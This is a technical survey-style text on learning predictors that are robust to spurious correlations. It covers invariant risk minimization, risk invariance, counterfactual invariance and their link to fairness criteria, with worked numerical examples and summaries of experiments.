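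*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes ways to test sufficiency with ordinary classifiers. One test trains a classifier to predict Y from the chosen features and the environment label, then compares it with a classifier given shuffled environment labels. If shuffling makes the predictions significantly worse, the environment carries information about Y that the features do not, and sufficiency fails. Another test checks whether Y helps predict the environment once the features are known.

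The number of subsets is also a problem, since thirty candidate variables have more than a billion. An efficient algorithm that works in general is unlikely to exist. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether a non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even for linear models with two environments. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about invariance. Practical methods therefore discard unpromising variables first or make further assumptions.

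Zhang and colleagues use a Bayesian model instead of testing subsets one by one. The model compares two explanations for each variable. Either the variable helps determine Y, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or Y helps determine the variable, with a separate coefficient for each environment. Differences between environments are evidence about which explanation is right. The guarantees assume a linear model with normally distributed noise, which describes photographs and text poorly.

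### Invariant risk minimization

Pixels are not plausible candidates for the direct causes of anything. In a photograph of a cow, the relevant variables are things like the shape of the animal, and no column of the dataset records them. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning the features and the predictor together. Their method, invariant risk minimization, looks for features φ and a final classifier w that solve

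minimise over φ, w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Here Rᵉ is the expected loss in environment e, and w ∘ φ means applying φ first and then w. Minimizing the sum favors accuracy. The constraint means that retraining the final classifier w in any single environment, with φ fixed, would not lower the loss there.

With squared error or cross-entropy, the best final classifier predicts the average label given φ(X). The constraint therefore requires this average to be the same function of φ(X) in every environment. For a binary label, the average determines the whole distribution, so the constraint amounts to sufficiency. For other labels it can be weaker, as Patel notes, and the leading example from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates the gap:

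- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The value of σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so invariant risk minimization accepts X₁ and rejects the pair. But Y varies more around X₁ in the second environment than in the first, so even X₁ fails strict sufficiency and the residual test of invariant causal prediction.

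Using only X₁ increases the error in the training environments. In the first, the expected squared error is 10 with X₁ alone and 0.91 with both variables. Ignoring X₂ is worthwhile only if its behaviour may change. If a fault fixed X₂ at one million, the predictor using both variables would have a squared error of nearly a trillion, while the error of the predictor using only X₁ would not change.

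Minimising the loss in the worst training environment does not give the same protection. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the losses in the training environments. In the example, minimising any such average still gives X₂ a large coefficient. The predictor is protected when σ² is between 10 and 20, but not outside that range.

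Solving the constrained problem exactly is impractical, since every candidate φ requires a separate optimisation in each environment. The version that people actually use, IRMv1, lets φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies the output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1:

minimise over φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w · φ)‖² ], with the gradient ∇w taken at w = 1

The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if we scaled all outputs up or down slightly, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the numerical example, a classifier trained on the pooled data is underconfident in the environment where Z agrees with Y 90% of the time and overconfident in the one where it agrees 80% of the time. Scaling the outputs up would lower the loss in the first environment, and scaling them down would lower it in the second, so the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero for the best classifier based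 on C alone.

But checking one dummy number is a much weaker test than checking every possible final classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that a predictor could have zero penalty without being invariant, and left open whether the loss term would always rule out such predictors. The penalty also makes the optimisation non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

### What the environments must supply

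All these methods need environments in which the strength of the spurious relationship differs. Two random halves of one dataset don't help, because every relationship is equally strong in both. If all cows stood on grass in every country, grass would satisfy sufficiency across countries, and no amount of data from those countries would reveal that relying on it was a mistake.

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all valid environments if the training environments are sufficiently varied and there are more than d − r + d/r of them, where d is the number of input features and r is the number of independent directions that φ keeps. With ten features and five directions, that means at least eight training environments. Two were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a corresponding result for nonlinear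 models.

The mechanism for Y must also stay the same. If one hospital diagnoses pneumonia by stricter criteria than another, the same lungs can get different labels, and even the true causes lose their stable relation to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this requirement slightly by letting the noise in Y vary within limits, provided the average of Y given its direct causes doesn't change. Invariance can also break when some causes of the label are hidden and their distribution shifts, as *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) explains.

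An analyst who has only one dataset can sometimes create environments by splitting it. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if there are no hidden common causes and the splitting variable is not an effect of Y, for example because it precedes Y in time. It could be acceptable to split patients by year of admission, but not by length of stay, because the illness affects how long they stay.

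When the conditions hold, predictive invariance protects against very large shifts. Bühlmann shows that, among linear predictors, the one with the causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case squared error over all environments that do not change the mechanism for Y. These include environments far more extreme than any in the training data.

### Evidence from text classifiers

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested IRMv1 on text in November 2026. The researchers used three mechanisms to add shortcuts to each of three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film descriptions), which gave nine tasks. In most of them, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and it reversed completely in the test data. IRMv1 was more accurate than ordinary training on all nine reversed test sets, by between 7 and 58 percentage points, but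 between 2 and 12 points less accurate on data like the training data.

The advantage came from the differences between environments. When the researchers made the shortcut equally strong in both, the penalty had no difference to detect and the advantage disappeared. The advantage generally grew as they widened the gap in the shortcut's strength.

They also used real biographies, in which gender predicts profession. For ten pairs of professions, they resampled the data so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession, then reversed the association for the test. Average accuracy was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRMv1. Accuracy rose for every pair, but for attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47%, up from 8%, which is worse than guessing.

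A third experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. Ordinary training gave 87% accuracy when the name appeared with its usual sentiment and 57% when it appeared with the opposite one. With a strong penalty these figures were 73% and 67%, so the model relied on the names much less. But accuracy on reviews without inserted names also fell, from 76% to 72%.

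These results are better than the method's reputation suggests. Lopez-Paz, one of its inventors, concedes that the evidence that it beat ordinary training was limited. Earlier benchmarks with naturally occurring environments, such as different genres of text, showed little or no consistent benefit. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the 2026 experiments built their environments around a shortcut the researchers already knew, while natural environments may not vary the shortcut enough. The experiments also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so they did not test what happens when the whole network can adapt to the penalty.

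If building useful environments requires knowing the shortcut, and we have recorded it, we can also directly specify the changes in the shortcut's association with the label that a predictor should be robust to.

### Risk invariance: equal loss whatever the association

Makar and colleagues do this for a binary label Y and a binary spurious variable Z. Their problem is anti-causal, with Y and Z confounded and both affecting X. Y affects X only through a core feature X\*, such as the shape of the bird in a photograph whose background is Z. They then consider all distributions of the form

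P_t(X, X\*, Y, Z) = P(X | X\*, Z) · P(X\* | Y) · P(Y) · P_t(Z | Y)

Only the last factor varies. Water birds may appear over water nearly always, half the time or never, but the share of water birds and the way bird and background produce a picture stay the same.

A predictor is *risk-invariant* if its expected loss is the same under every distribution in this family. In the numerical example, the classifier that follows C is risk-invariant, while the accuracy of the classifier that follows Z can range from 0% to 100%. A constant prediction is also risk-invariant, so the aim is to find the risk-invariant predictor with the lowest loss.

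One member of the family, the *unconfounded distribution* P°, makes this easier. Under P°, Z has the same overall frequency as in training but is independent of Y. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor under P° is the best risk-invariant predictor for the whole family. The proof has three steps.

1. Under P°, once we know X\*, the rest of the input reflects only Z and noise, neither of which says anything about Y. The best predictor therefore depends on X\* alone.
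2. Every distribution in the family has the same P(Y) and the same P(X\* | Y). A predictor that depends only on X\* therefore has the same joint distribution with Y, and the same expected loss, in all of them.
3. Any other risk-invariant predictor has the same loss everywhere as it has under P°, and no predictor has a lower loss under P° than the best one.

A similar argument covers predictors that are not risk-invariant. Their worst loss in the family is at least their loss under P°, since P° belongs to the family, and their loss under P° is at least that of the best predictor there. So the predictor from the proof also has the smallest worst-case loss. This would not follow if we left P° out of the family because we knew that Z would always remain informative.

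We rarely have data from P°, but we can imitate it by reweighting the training examples. This requires overlap, meaning that every combination of Y and Z that would occur if they were independent must also occur in the training data. For example, if the training data has no pictures of water birds over land, reweighting can't supply them.

The proof also assumes that X\* is recoverable from X. If Z obscures this core feature, the best predictor under P° need not be risk-invariant. Suppose X\* equals Y, and the input records only the sum X = X\* + Z, with Z equal to 0 or 1 equally often under P°. A sum of 0 or 2 determines the label but a sum of 1 does not, so the best predictor under P° is certain in the first two cases and gives 50% in the third. This predictor is perfect if Z always agrees with Y, because the sum is then never 1, but it is no better than chance if Z never agrees with Y,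 because the sum is then always 1.

### Why conditional independence gives equal risk

Counterfactually invariant predictors keep their expected loss in anti-causal data because, among cases with the same label, their predictions have the same distribution for every value of Z. Any predictor with this pattern, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, is risk-invariant across the family, whether or not it is counterfactually invariant. Write r(y, z) for the average loss among cases with label y and spurious value z. The expected loss under a member of the family is

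R_t(f) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P_t(z | y) · r(y, z)

P(X | Y, Z) is the same throughout the family, so r(y, z) is too. By conditional independence, r(y, z) does not depend on z, and we can write it as r(y). The probabilities P_t(z | y) add up to 1 for each y, which leaves

R_t(f) = Σ_y P(y) · r(y)

The varying factor no longer appears. This derivation requires only that P(Y) and P(X | Y, Z) be fixed; it doesn't require overlap or a recoverable core feature.

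By Bayes' rule, the same condition gives sufficiency for the prediction, since P(f(X) | Y) and P(Y) do not vary within the family. Without conditional independence, one form of predictive invariance can hold while the other fails. In the regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the average of Y given X₁ never changes, yet the squared error of the predictor based on X₁ doubles from 10 to 20 between the training environments. Similarly, a score can correspond to the same outcome probability in two hospitals and still be wrong more often in the one with more borderline patients.

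Equal risk does not always imply conditional independence. Because P_t(Z | Y) can take any value, equal risk forces r(y, 0) = r(y, 1) for each label. For a yes-or-no classifier with a loss that counts mistakes, this means equal error rates and therefore conditional independence. A classifier that outputs probabilities can satisfy the same equality without conditional independence. Suppose that, among cases with Y = 1, all those with Z = 0 get a prediction of 50%, while half of those with Z = 1 get 40% and the other half 62.5%. The average cross-entropy is the same in both groups, because 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.5², but the predictions differ between them.

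## Which independence to expect depends on the causal structure

Counterfactual invariance implies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y in anti-causal data, but when the features cause the label, a counterfactually invariant predictor can violate that condition and satisfy a different one. Nobody observes both X(z) and X(z') for the same case, so these independences are the main observable consequence of counterfactual invariance in ordinary data, and an analyst who tests for the wrong one may reject an invariant predictor.

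Veitch and colleagues prove which independence to look for. If f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then

- in the anti-causal graph, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y;
- in the causal direction without selection (confounding may be present), f(X) ⊥ Z;
- in the causal direction without confounding (selection may be present), and with a purely spurious association, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

### Reading the theorem off the graphs

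An invariant f depends only on the Z-free part of the input, X_Z^⊥, so it is enough to know when X_Z^⊥ and Z are independent. To check this, we list the paths between them. A path carries association unless it is blocked. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path, and so does a collider that we don't condition on.

In the anti-causal film problem, the paths are

- X_Z^⊥ ← Y ← U → Z (confounding)
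- X_Z^⊥ ← Y → S ← Z (selection, where S records whether a case enters the data)
- X_Z^⊥ ← Y → X_{Y∧Z} ← Z (the mixed part)

The first path is open, and so is the second, because a selected dataset contains only cases with one value of S. All three paths go through Y, and Y is not a collider on any of them, so conditioning on Y blocks them all. We can learn something about the rating from the genre, and something about the wording from the rating. Once we know the rating, the genre gives no more information about the part of the wording that it does not affect.

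In the causal direction with confounding, the arrow between Y and the Z-free part turns round:

- X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z
- X_Z^⊥ → Y ← X_{Y∧Z} ← Z

Now Y is a collider on both paths, so they are blocked unless we condition on Y. This gives f(X) ⊥ Z. Suppose that half of all product reviews have a useful topic. Independently, half of all products attract a generous crowd, who write positive reviews, while the other products get negative reviews. A review is voted helpful if its topic is useful or its crowd is generous. Topic and sentiment are then independent. But among the helpful reviews, every negative one has a useful topic, while only half of the positive ones do. A classifier that uses only topic is therefore invariant to sentiment but violates f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

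Selection in the causal direction gives the path X_Z^⊥ → Y → S ← Z, which is open in the selected data but blocked by conditioning on Y. Conditioning on Y also opens any path on which Y is a collider, so the third case excludes both confounding and a mixed part that affects the label. If confounding and selection occur together, neither independence is guaranteed, because the selection path is open unless we condition on Y, and doing so opens the confounding path.

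An analyst can't be cautious and require both. With f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the share of cases with Z = z that get the prediction ŷ is

P(f(X) = ŷ | Z = z) = Σ_y P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) P(Y = y | Z = z)

If Z and a binary Y are associated, the last factor changes with z. The sum can then stay constant only if P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) is the same for both labels, which would make the predictions independent of the label. Makar and D'Amour (2022) use this argument in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* to show that the best risk-invariant predictor violates f(X) ⊥ Z whenever Z and Y are associated.

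Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add the case where the label directly causes Z. The right condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. They prove that no single independence between features, Z and label is valid for every structure they consider, so any training method that always enforces the same one must fail on some dataset. They suggest this explains why methods do well on one kind of shift and badly on another in benchmarks.

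Data can sometimes help to identify the structure. In the simplest of their graphs, Kaur and colleagues can distinguish selection, confounding and direct causation by checking further independences, provided they have data from several environments and every spurious variable is recorded. This no longer works if the core features also vary between environments. The analyst then has to know how Z came to be associated with Y, but not the whole graph.

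### The same conditions as fairness criteria

When Z is race or sex, f(X) ⊥ Z is called *demographic parity* and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is called *equalized odds*. A lender satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of applicants in every group. It satisfies equalized odds if it approves the same share of every group among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would not. Since counterfactual invariance is the same condition as counterfactual fairness, a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy demographic parity in some causal structures and equalized odds in others.

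A third criterion, *calibration*, is Y ⊥ Z | f(X). Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, describe the dispute that made it famous. ProPublica journalists found that a score for predicting reoffending had different false positive rates for white and black defendants, which violates equalized odds. The organisation behind the score replied that the rates differed because the score was calibrated by race. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no score can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

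To resolve this, Veitch and colleagues suggest treating counterfactual fairness as the fundamental notion and using the causal structure to choose the observable criterion. They leave open whether this is ethically sound. Anthis and Veitch develop the idea for three ways bias can enter data.

| How bias enters | Example | Criterion that goes with counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Z affects whether the recorded label is correct | police record some groups' crimes more often | demographic parity |
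| inclusion in the data depends on Z and the label | richer patients and sick patients are more likely to have lab work | equalized odds |
| inclusion depends on Z and the features that cause the label | a bank has records only of people who chose to deal with it | calibration |

In the first row, the recorded label is a collider between actual behaviour and race, so the Z-free features are independent of race as long as we don't condition on the label. The third row has no counterpart in the theorem. Selection there makes race and the Z-free features dependent, so even a fair predictor gives different groups different scores. But race is related to repayment only through those features, so once we know them, race doesn't help us predict who repays.

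Anthis and Veitch call these correspondences equivalences, which is a stronger claim than the theorem makes. The stronger claim depends on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Calibration shows how much the claim relies on this assumption. As Liu and colleagues point out, a score that gives everybody the average outcome of their group is calibrated in any dataset, even though it depends only on the group. Conversely, a constant score is counterfactually fair but violates calibration if the groups repay at different rates. The correspondence holds only for scores that use all the information about the label in the Z-free features.

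Anthis and Veitch added a simulated protected class to census income data and introduced each kind of bias in turn. For each bias, a counterfactually fair predictor had a gap between groups of 0.004 or less on the criterion that the table pairs with that bias, and of about 0.08 or more on the other two. This supports the claim that counterfactual fairness implies the paired criterion, but not the converse, because they did not look for counterfactually unfair predictors that satisfy the criterion.

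Silva objects to the reverse step in general, arguing that causal models that no observation or experiment can tell apart may still allow different sets of counterfactually fair predictors, so no observable criterion can match them all. Fawkes and Evans likewise find that satisfying the independences gives little assurance about how invariant a predictor is.

The forward step is still useful because it lets us use data to refute a claim of fairness. In a simple case from Kusner and colleagues, X = αZ + e, so we can compute e from X and Z, and any predictor built on e must satisfy demographic parity. If the predictions differ between groups, the equation was wrong.

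*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar implication for university admissions: without confounding, counterfactually fair admissions satisfy demographic parity. Berkeley's admissions violated demographic parity because the university accepted a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants. Yet most departments did not favour men, and much of the gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Counterfactual fairness counts the effect of sex on the choice of department as part of its effect on admission. Someone who thinks the university is not responsible for that choice needs a narrower criterion that leaves this effect out.

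### When only the environment is on record

The theorem assumes that somebody recorded Z, but often the only record is of where each case came from. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) begins with a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in 11 Thai clinics. The model's performance varied widely between clinics, and the likely reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of pupil-dilating eye drops. In this example, E is the clinic and Z is the set of these factors, which nobody had listed in advance.

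Wang and Veitch assume that Z affects the input but not the label Y, and that an unrecorded variable U affects both Z and Y. For instance, staff may be more likely to leave the light on for patients who see badly. The environments differ only in the distribution of U, so every causal mechanism is the same in all of them and only the association between Z and Y changes. They go through all the graphs that meet these conditions and find three families.

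| Family | Structure | Example | What invariant features φ(X) satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| anti-causal | Y causes the Z-free part; U affects Y | eye disease damages blood vessels that the photo shows | φ(X) ⊥ E given Y |
| confounded outcome | the Z-free part causes Y; U also affects Y | readers judge a review by its content, but upbeat readers are more generous | φ(X) ⊥ E |
| confounded descendant | the Z-free part causes Y; U affects Y only through it | medical tests reflect the causes and the effects of a disease, and patients' demographics vary by hospital | Y ⊥ E given φ(X) |

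We can read these independences off the graphs as before. E influences the data only through U. In the first family, the path is E → U → Y → X_Z^⊥, and conditioning on Y blocks it. In the second, the path is E → U → Y ← X_Z^⊥, and the collider at Y blocks it without any conditioning. In the third, the path is E → U → X_Z^⊥ → Y, and conditioning on X_Z^⊥ blocks it. Wang and Veitch state the third result for all counterfactually invariant features, but it needs the same proviso as calibration. A constant φ is invariant, but the result fails for it if hospitals have different shares of sick patients.

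The third condition is sufficiency, the target of invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization. Methods that target sufficiency therefore implicitly assume that the data belong to the third family.

The theorem for a recorded Z does not cover that family, because U is a common cause of Z and the part of X that Z does not affect. A predictor that ignored Z in that family could violate both f(X) ⊥ Z and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

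In the first two families, the formulas for E have the same form as the formulas for Z. Veitch and colleagues call the match in the anti-causal case "essentially a coincidence". E comes before U and changes how common each value of U is, whereas Z comes after U and changes the input. With reviews, Z might be the score and E the website. We may want a prediction that wouldn't change if the score had been different, but we have no reason to want one that wouldn't change if the review had been written for another website, where the standard of writing may be higher.

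A predictor can also satisfy one formula and fail the other. Suppose Z agrees with the label 90% of the time in each of two hospitals. A predictor that follows Z satisfies f(X) ⊥ E | Y, because the hospitals don't differ in any way that would reveal its reliance on Z, but it badly fails f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

If both Z and E are recorded, the independence condition may need to include both. Kaur and colleagues show that when the core features differ between environments, E links those features to Z, and only independences conditional on E remain valid. One of their image datasets has different toy objects in each environment, so the right condition for it is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, E.

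### Why a change in P(Y) defeats invariant risk minimization

In anti-causal data, the distribution of the features given the label is stable, but sufficiency concerns the reverse, which also depends on P(Y). In the numerical example, P(Y = 1 | C = 1) is 0.80 when half of all cases have Y = 1. If another environment has Y = 1 in 80% of cases, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | C = 1) = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

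For C = 0, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50. C depends on Y as before, but the best final classifier on top of C differs between the environments, so C violates the constraint of invariant risk minimization. Using no features doesn't help, because the best constant prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.8. According to Wang and Veitch, usually no representation satisfies the constraint in anti-causal problems where P(Y) varies.

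They repair the method by weighting each example in environment e by P₀(Y)/P_e(Y), where P₀ is any fixed distribution of labels. If P₀ gives both labels equal probability, examples in the second environment get a weight of 0.625 when Y = 1 and 2.5 when Y = 0. Among examples with C = 1, the weighted share with Y = 1 is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), which is 80% again.

Wang and Veitch tested this on a problem with two input bits. The first bit agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The second agreed with it between 80% and 95% of the time in four training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. They made one label much more common than the other in each training environment and ran IRMv1. The resulting classifier predicted the positive label only if both bits were positive, which gives 42.5% accuracy on the test data. With the weights, the classifier followed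 the first bit and ignored the second, which gives 75%, the best possible.

They then produced the same kind of imbalance by drawing the first bit before the label, with different frequencies in each environment, and generating the label from it. This is the third family, where the label's distribution given the first bit is stable. Plain IRMv1 now found the 75% classifier, while the weighted version learned to output zero for every input. Weighting had destroyed the stable relation, so that the first bit matched the label in about 61% of cases in two of the environments and 72% in the other two.

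So an analyst cannot tell from unequal label frequencies alone whether to correct for them. Wang and Veitch note that people who use invariant risk minimization routinely balance the labels first, often without reporting it. Balancing the labels changes which causal structure the method is suited to.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, the standard demonstration of invariant risk minimization, hides this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured digit images so that colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test. They flipped the digit's class 25% of the time to get the label, then chose the colour according to the label.

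| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Arjovsky and colleagues built the data so that the digit causes the label and the label causes the colour, which makes sufficiency the right condition. But the two labels are about equally common and the flips are symmetric, so drawing a label first and then a digit that matches it 75% of the time would produce practically the same data, and that process is anti-causal. Since P(Y) is the same in all environments, both causal directions are consistent with the data, and digit shape satisfies both Y ⊥ E | φ(X) and φ(X) ⊥ E | Y. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods which match the features' distribution given the label could in principle do equally well here,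 but add that those methods would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

That is true but covers only half of the comparison. If a change in the mix of digits changes how often each label occurs, sufficiency holds and the other condition fails. The reverse happens if a change in label frequency changes the mix of digits. The balanced dataset can't show which method is better because it lacks the kind of variation that would distinguish them.

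IRMv1's success on this dataset is also rather fragile. When Kaur and colleagues ran it with a standard random search over settings, it reached 50% accuracy on the reversed colours. Their method, which penalises dependence on the recorded colour among cases with the same label and environment, reached 70%.

In real image problems, too, it is not always obvious whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two students disagree about this. One has heard that recognising handwritten digits is anti-causal, since the writer had a digit in mind and then drew it. The other replies that most labels come from people who look at the finished picture, so the picture causes the label. Both can be right, because they are talking about different labels. By this reasoning, predicting a radiologist's opinion from an X-ray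 is a causal problem, while predicting a biopsy result from the same X-ray may be an anti-causal one.

### The numerical example under every criterion

The numerical example is anti-causal and purely spurious, and it compares two predictors. The first uses only C and gives Y = 1 a probability of 80% or 20%, depending on C. The second uses both C and Z and is the best predictor in training. The rows that involve E use two environments. Z agrees with Y 90% of the time in the first, which is the training set, and 70% of the time in the second. Both predictors are trained in the first environment and are not retrained for the second.

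| Criterion | C alone | C and Z |
|---|---|---|
| counterfactual invariance | passes | fails: with C = 1, changing Z moves the prediction from 97% to 31% |
| f ⊥ Z given Y | passes | fails: with Y = 1, the average prediction is 92% if Z = 1 and 25% if Z = 0 |
| f ⊥ Z | fails: C = 1 in 74% of cases with Z = 1 and in 26% with Z = 0 | fails: the average prediction is 90% if Z = 1 and 10% if Z = 0 |
| Y ⊥ Z given f | fails: with C = 1, the chance that Y = 1 is 97% if Z = 1 and 31% if Z = 0 | passes |
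| Y ⊥ E given f, same P(Y) | passes: 80% in both when C = 1 | fails: with C = 1 and Z = 0, the chance that Y = 1 moves from 31% to 63% |
| Y ⊥ E given f, P(Y = 1) rises to 80% | fails: 80% becomes 94% | fails: 31% becomes 87% |
| f ⊥ E given Y | passes, even if P(Y) changes | fails: with Y = 1, the average prediction falls from 85% to 72% |
| equal risk, same P(Y) | passes: 80% accurate in both | fails: accuracy falls from 90% to 70% |

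Two rows would mislead someone who applied them without considering the graph. C fails f ⊥ Z even though Z has no effect on it, because both are associated with the label. Among predictors based on C alone, only constant ones satisfy this condition. Even if a predictor can also use Z and randomize, the most accurate yes-or-no rule that satisfies f ⊥ Z in the training data is right only 57% of the time, compared with 80% for C.

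The row for Y ⊥ Z given f is worse, because the predictor that relies on Z satisfies the condition and the one that ignores Z violates it. Liu and colleagues explain that the best predictor's output is the probability of the label given everything in the input, so if the input includes Z, learning Z afterwards adds no information about the label. They also prove that a nearly optimal predictor approximately satisfies the condition. For squared error, the average violation is at most four times the square root of the gap between the predictor's expected loss and the lowest possible loss for a predictor that knows X and Z. If that gap is 0.0001, the average violation is at most 0.04. Under the same conditions, a predictor close to the optimum must clearly violate f ⊥ Z, and in general f ⊥ Z | Y as well, if the groups have different base rates.

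Sufficiency with respect to a recorded Z therefore mostly measures how well trained the model is. Even a predictor that uses only Z satisfies it. Sufficiency tests for spurious reliance only when we require it with respect to E.

### Different sets of predictors, the same optimum

The two criteria allow different predictors even in the purely spurious anti-causal case with P(Y) fixed, where they are closest. Every counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, and every predictor that satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is risk-invariant. Neither converse is true. The coin-flip predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y but isn't counterfactually invariant, because its output changes whenever Z changes. Some predictors that output probabilities are risk-invariant but don't satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

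The same predictor is nevertheless best in all three sets. Makar and colleagues proved that if the input determines the core feature X\*, the best risk-invariant predictor uses only X\*. Z does not affect X\*, so this predictor is also counterfactually invariant. Because it is the best predictor in the largest set and also belongs to the smallest, no predictor in any of the three performs better. In the numerical example, this predictor uses C alone. With P(Y) fixed, C is also the best choice of features under sufficiency.

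For data of this kind, an analyst who wants only the best predictor can use whichever criterion is easiest to enforce. Judging whether real data are of this kind takes medical or linguistic knowledge more than statistics. Makar and D'Amour think it plausible for pneumonia in chest X-rays with the patient's sex as Z, because sex hardly changes how pneumonia looks on the image. They do not think it plausible for heart conditions in electrocardiograms with age as Z, because the same condition looks very different in a child and in an adult. A model that ignored age would lose information needed to read the trace.

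## Whether passing an independence test shows counterfactual invariance

If a predictor fails the independence test that fits the causal graph, it is not counterfactually invariant, but passing the test does not show that it is. Fawkes and Evans prove that a predictor can pass even if changing Z would change every one of its predictions.

### What a pass does establish

Fawkes and Evans start with the direction that does hold, and state it for any causal graph. A set of variables S is a *valid adjustment set* for Z and the prediction if

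P(f(X(z)) = ŷ) = Σ_s P(f(X) = ŷ | S = s, Z = z) P(S = s)

This means we can work out what would happen if we set Z to z for everybody by looking at cases with Z = z, group by group, and weighting the groups by their size in the whole population. In a graph, S must block every path between Z and the prediction except the directed ones, through which Z affects the prediction. S must also contain no descendant of a variable on a directed path.

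A counterfactually invariant f satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | S for every valid adjustment set S. Among cases with the same S, Z is effectively assigned at random, so predictions can differ systematically with Z only if Z affects them, and Z has no effect on the predictions of an invariant f. In the film problem, the rating Y is a valid adjustment set, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. In the helpfulness problem with confounding, the empty set is valid, so f(X) ⊥ Z. The set {Y} is not valid there because the votes Y descend from the text, which lies on the path from sentiment to prediction.

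A partial converse holds when S is a valid adjustment set, because f(X) ⊥ Z | S is then equivalent to the distributional version of invariance given S. Passing the test therefore shows, as a randomised experiment would, that within each group defined by S, setting Z to different values gives the same distribution of predictions. *DISCO* (2025) similarly shows, for an assumed anti-causal model, that if predictions are independent of the other recorded variables given the label, the average counterfactual effects that run through those variables are zero.

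These results concern groups, and counterfactual invariance concerns each case.

### One dataset, many causal models

Fawkes and Evans show how large the gap between independence and counterfactual invariance is, using just two binary variables, Z and a prediction Ŷ, with no confounding. If we hold everything about a case fixed except Z, its prediction must follow one of four response functions: always 0, always 1, copy Z, or reverse Z. A causal model then amounts to the share of cases that follow each function.

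Suppose that the prediction passes the test, so that P(Ŷ = 0 | Z) = p for both values of Z. When Z is 0, the zeros come from "always 0" and "copy". When Z is 1, they come from "always 0" and "reverse". Copy and reverse must therefore have equal shares. If we call the share of "always 0" λ, the shares are

- always 0: λ
- always 1: 1 − 2p + λ
- copy: p − λ
- reverse: p − λ

No share can be negative, so λ must lie between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. The probability that changing Z leaves the prediction the same is 1 − 2p + 2λ. With p = 0.3, the possible models include these:

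| λ | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copy | Reverse | Prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 55% | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All of them produce the same records, and would produce the same results in a randomised experiment. Only the last is invariant.

With p = 0.5, the probability that the prediction stays the same can be anything from 0 to 100%. With p = 0.3 it is at least 40%, but only because one prediction is more common than the other, and this minimum can be misleading. If a screening model flags 1% of people whatever their value of Z, at least 98% of predictions would stay the same. But copy and reverse, at 1% each, could account for all the flags, in which case every flagged person would have been cleared had Z been different.

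A failed test is more informative because it puts a lower limit on violations. If the model predicts 0 for 30% of one group and 50% of the other, the same algebra shows that changing Z must change at least 20% of predictions. Independence never puts an upper limit on violations. Fawkes and Evans extend this result to larger models by adding any number of other variables that are independent of the original two. Every possible independence then holds, but with p = 0.5 the probability of an unchanged prediction can still be anything from 0 to 1.

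*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* reaches a similar conclusion about a real dispute. If nothing confounds applicants' choice of department with their admission, and sex has no direct effect on admission, then admission is independent of sex given department. Any dataset with this independence fits a model in which sex has no direct effect, but the independence would also hold if the university tossed a fair coin for each applicant and admitted them according to sex XOR department XOR coin. The test can therefore show unfairness, but fairness remains "undecidable" when the data pass.

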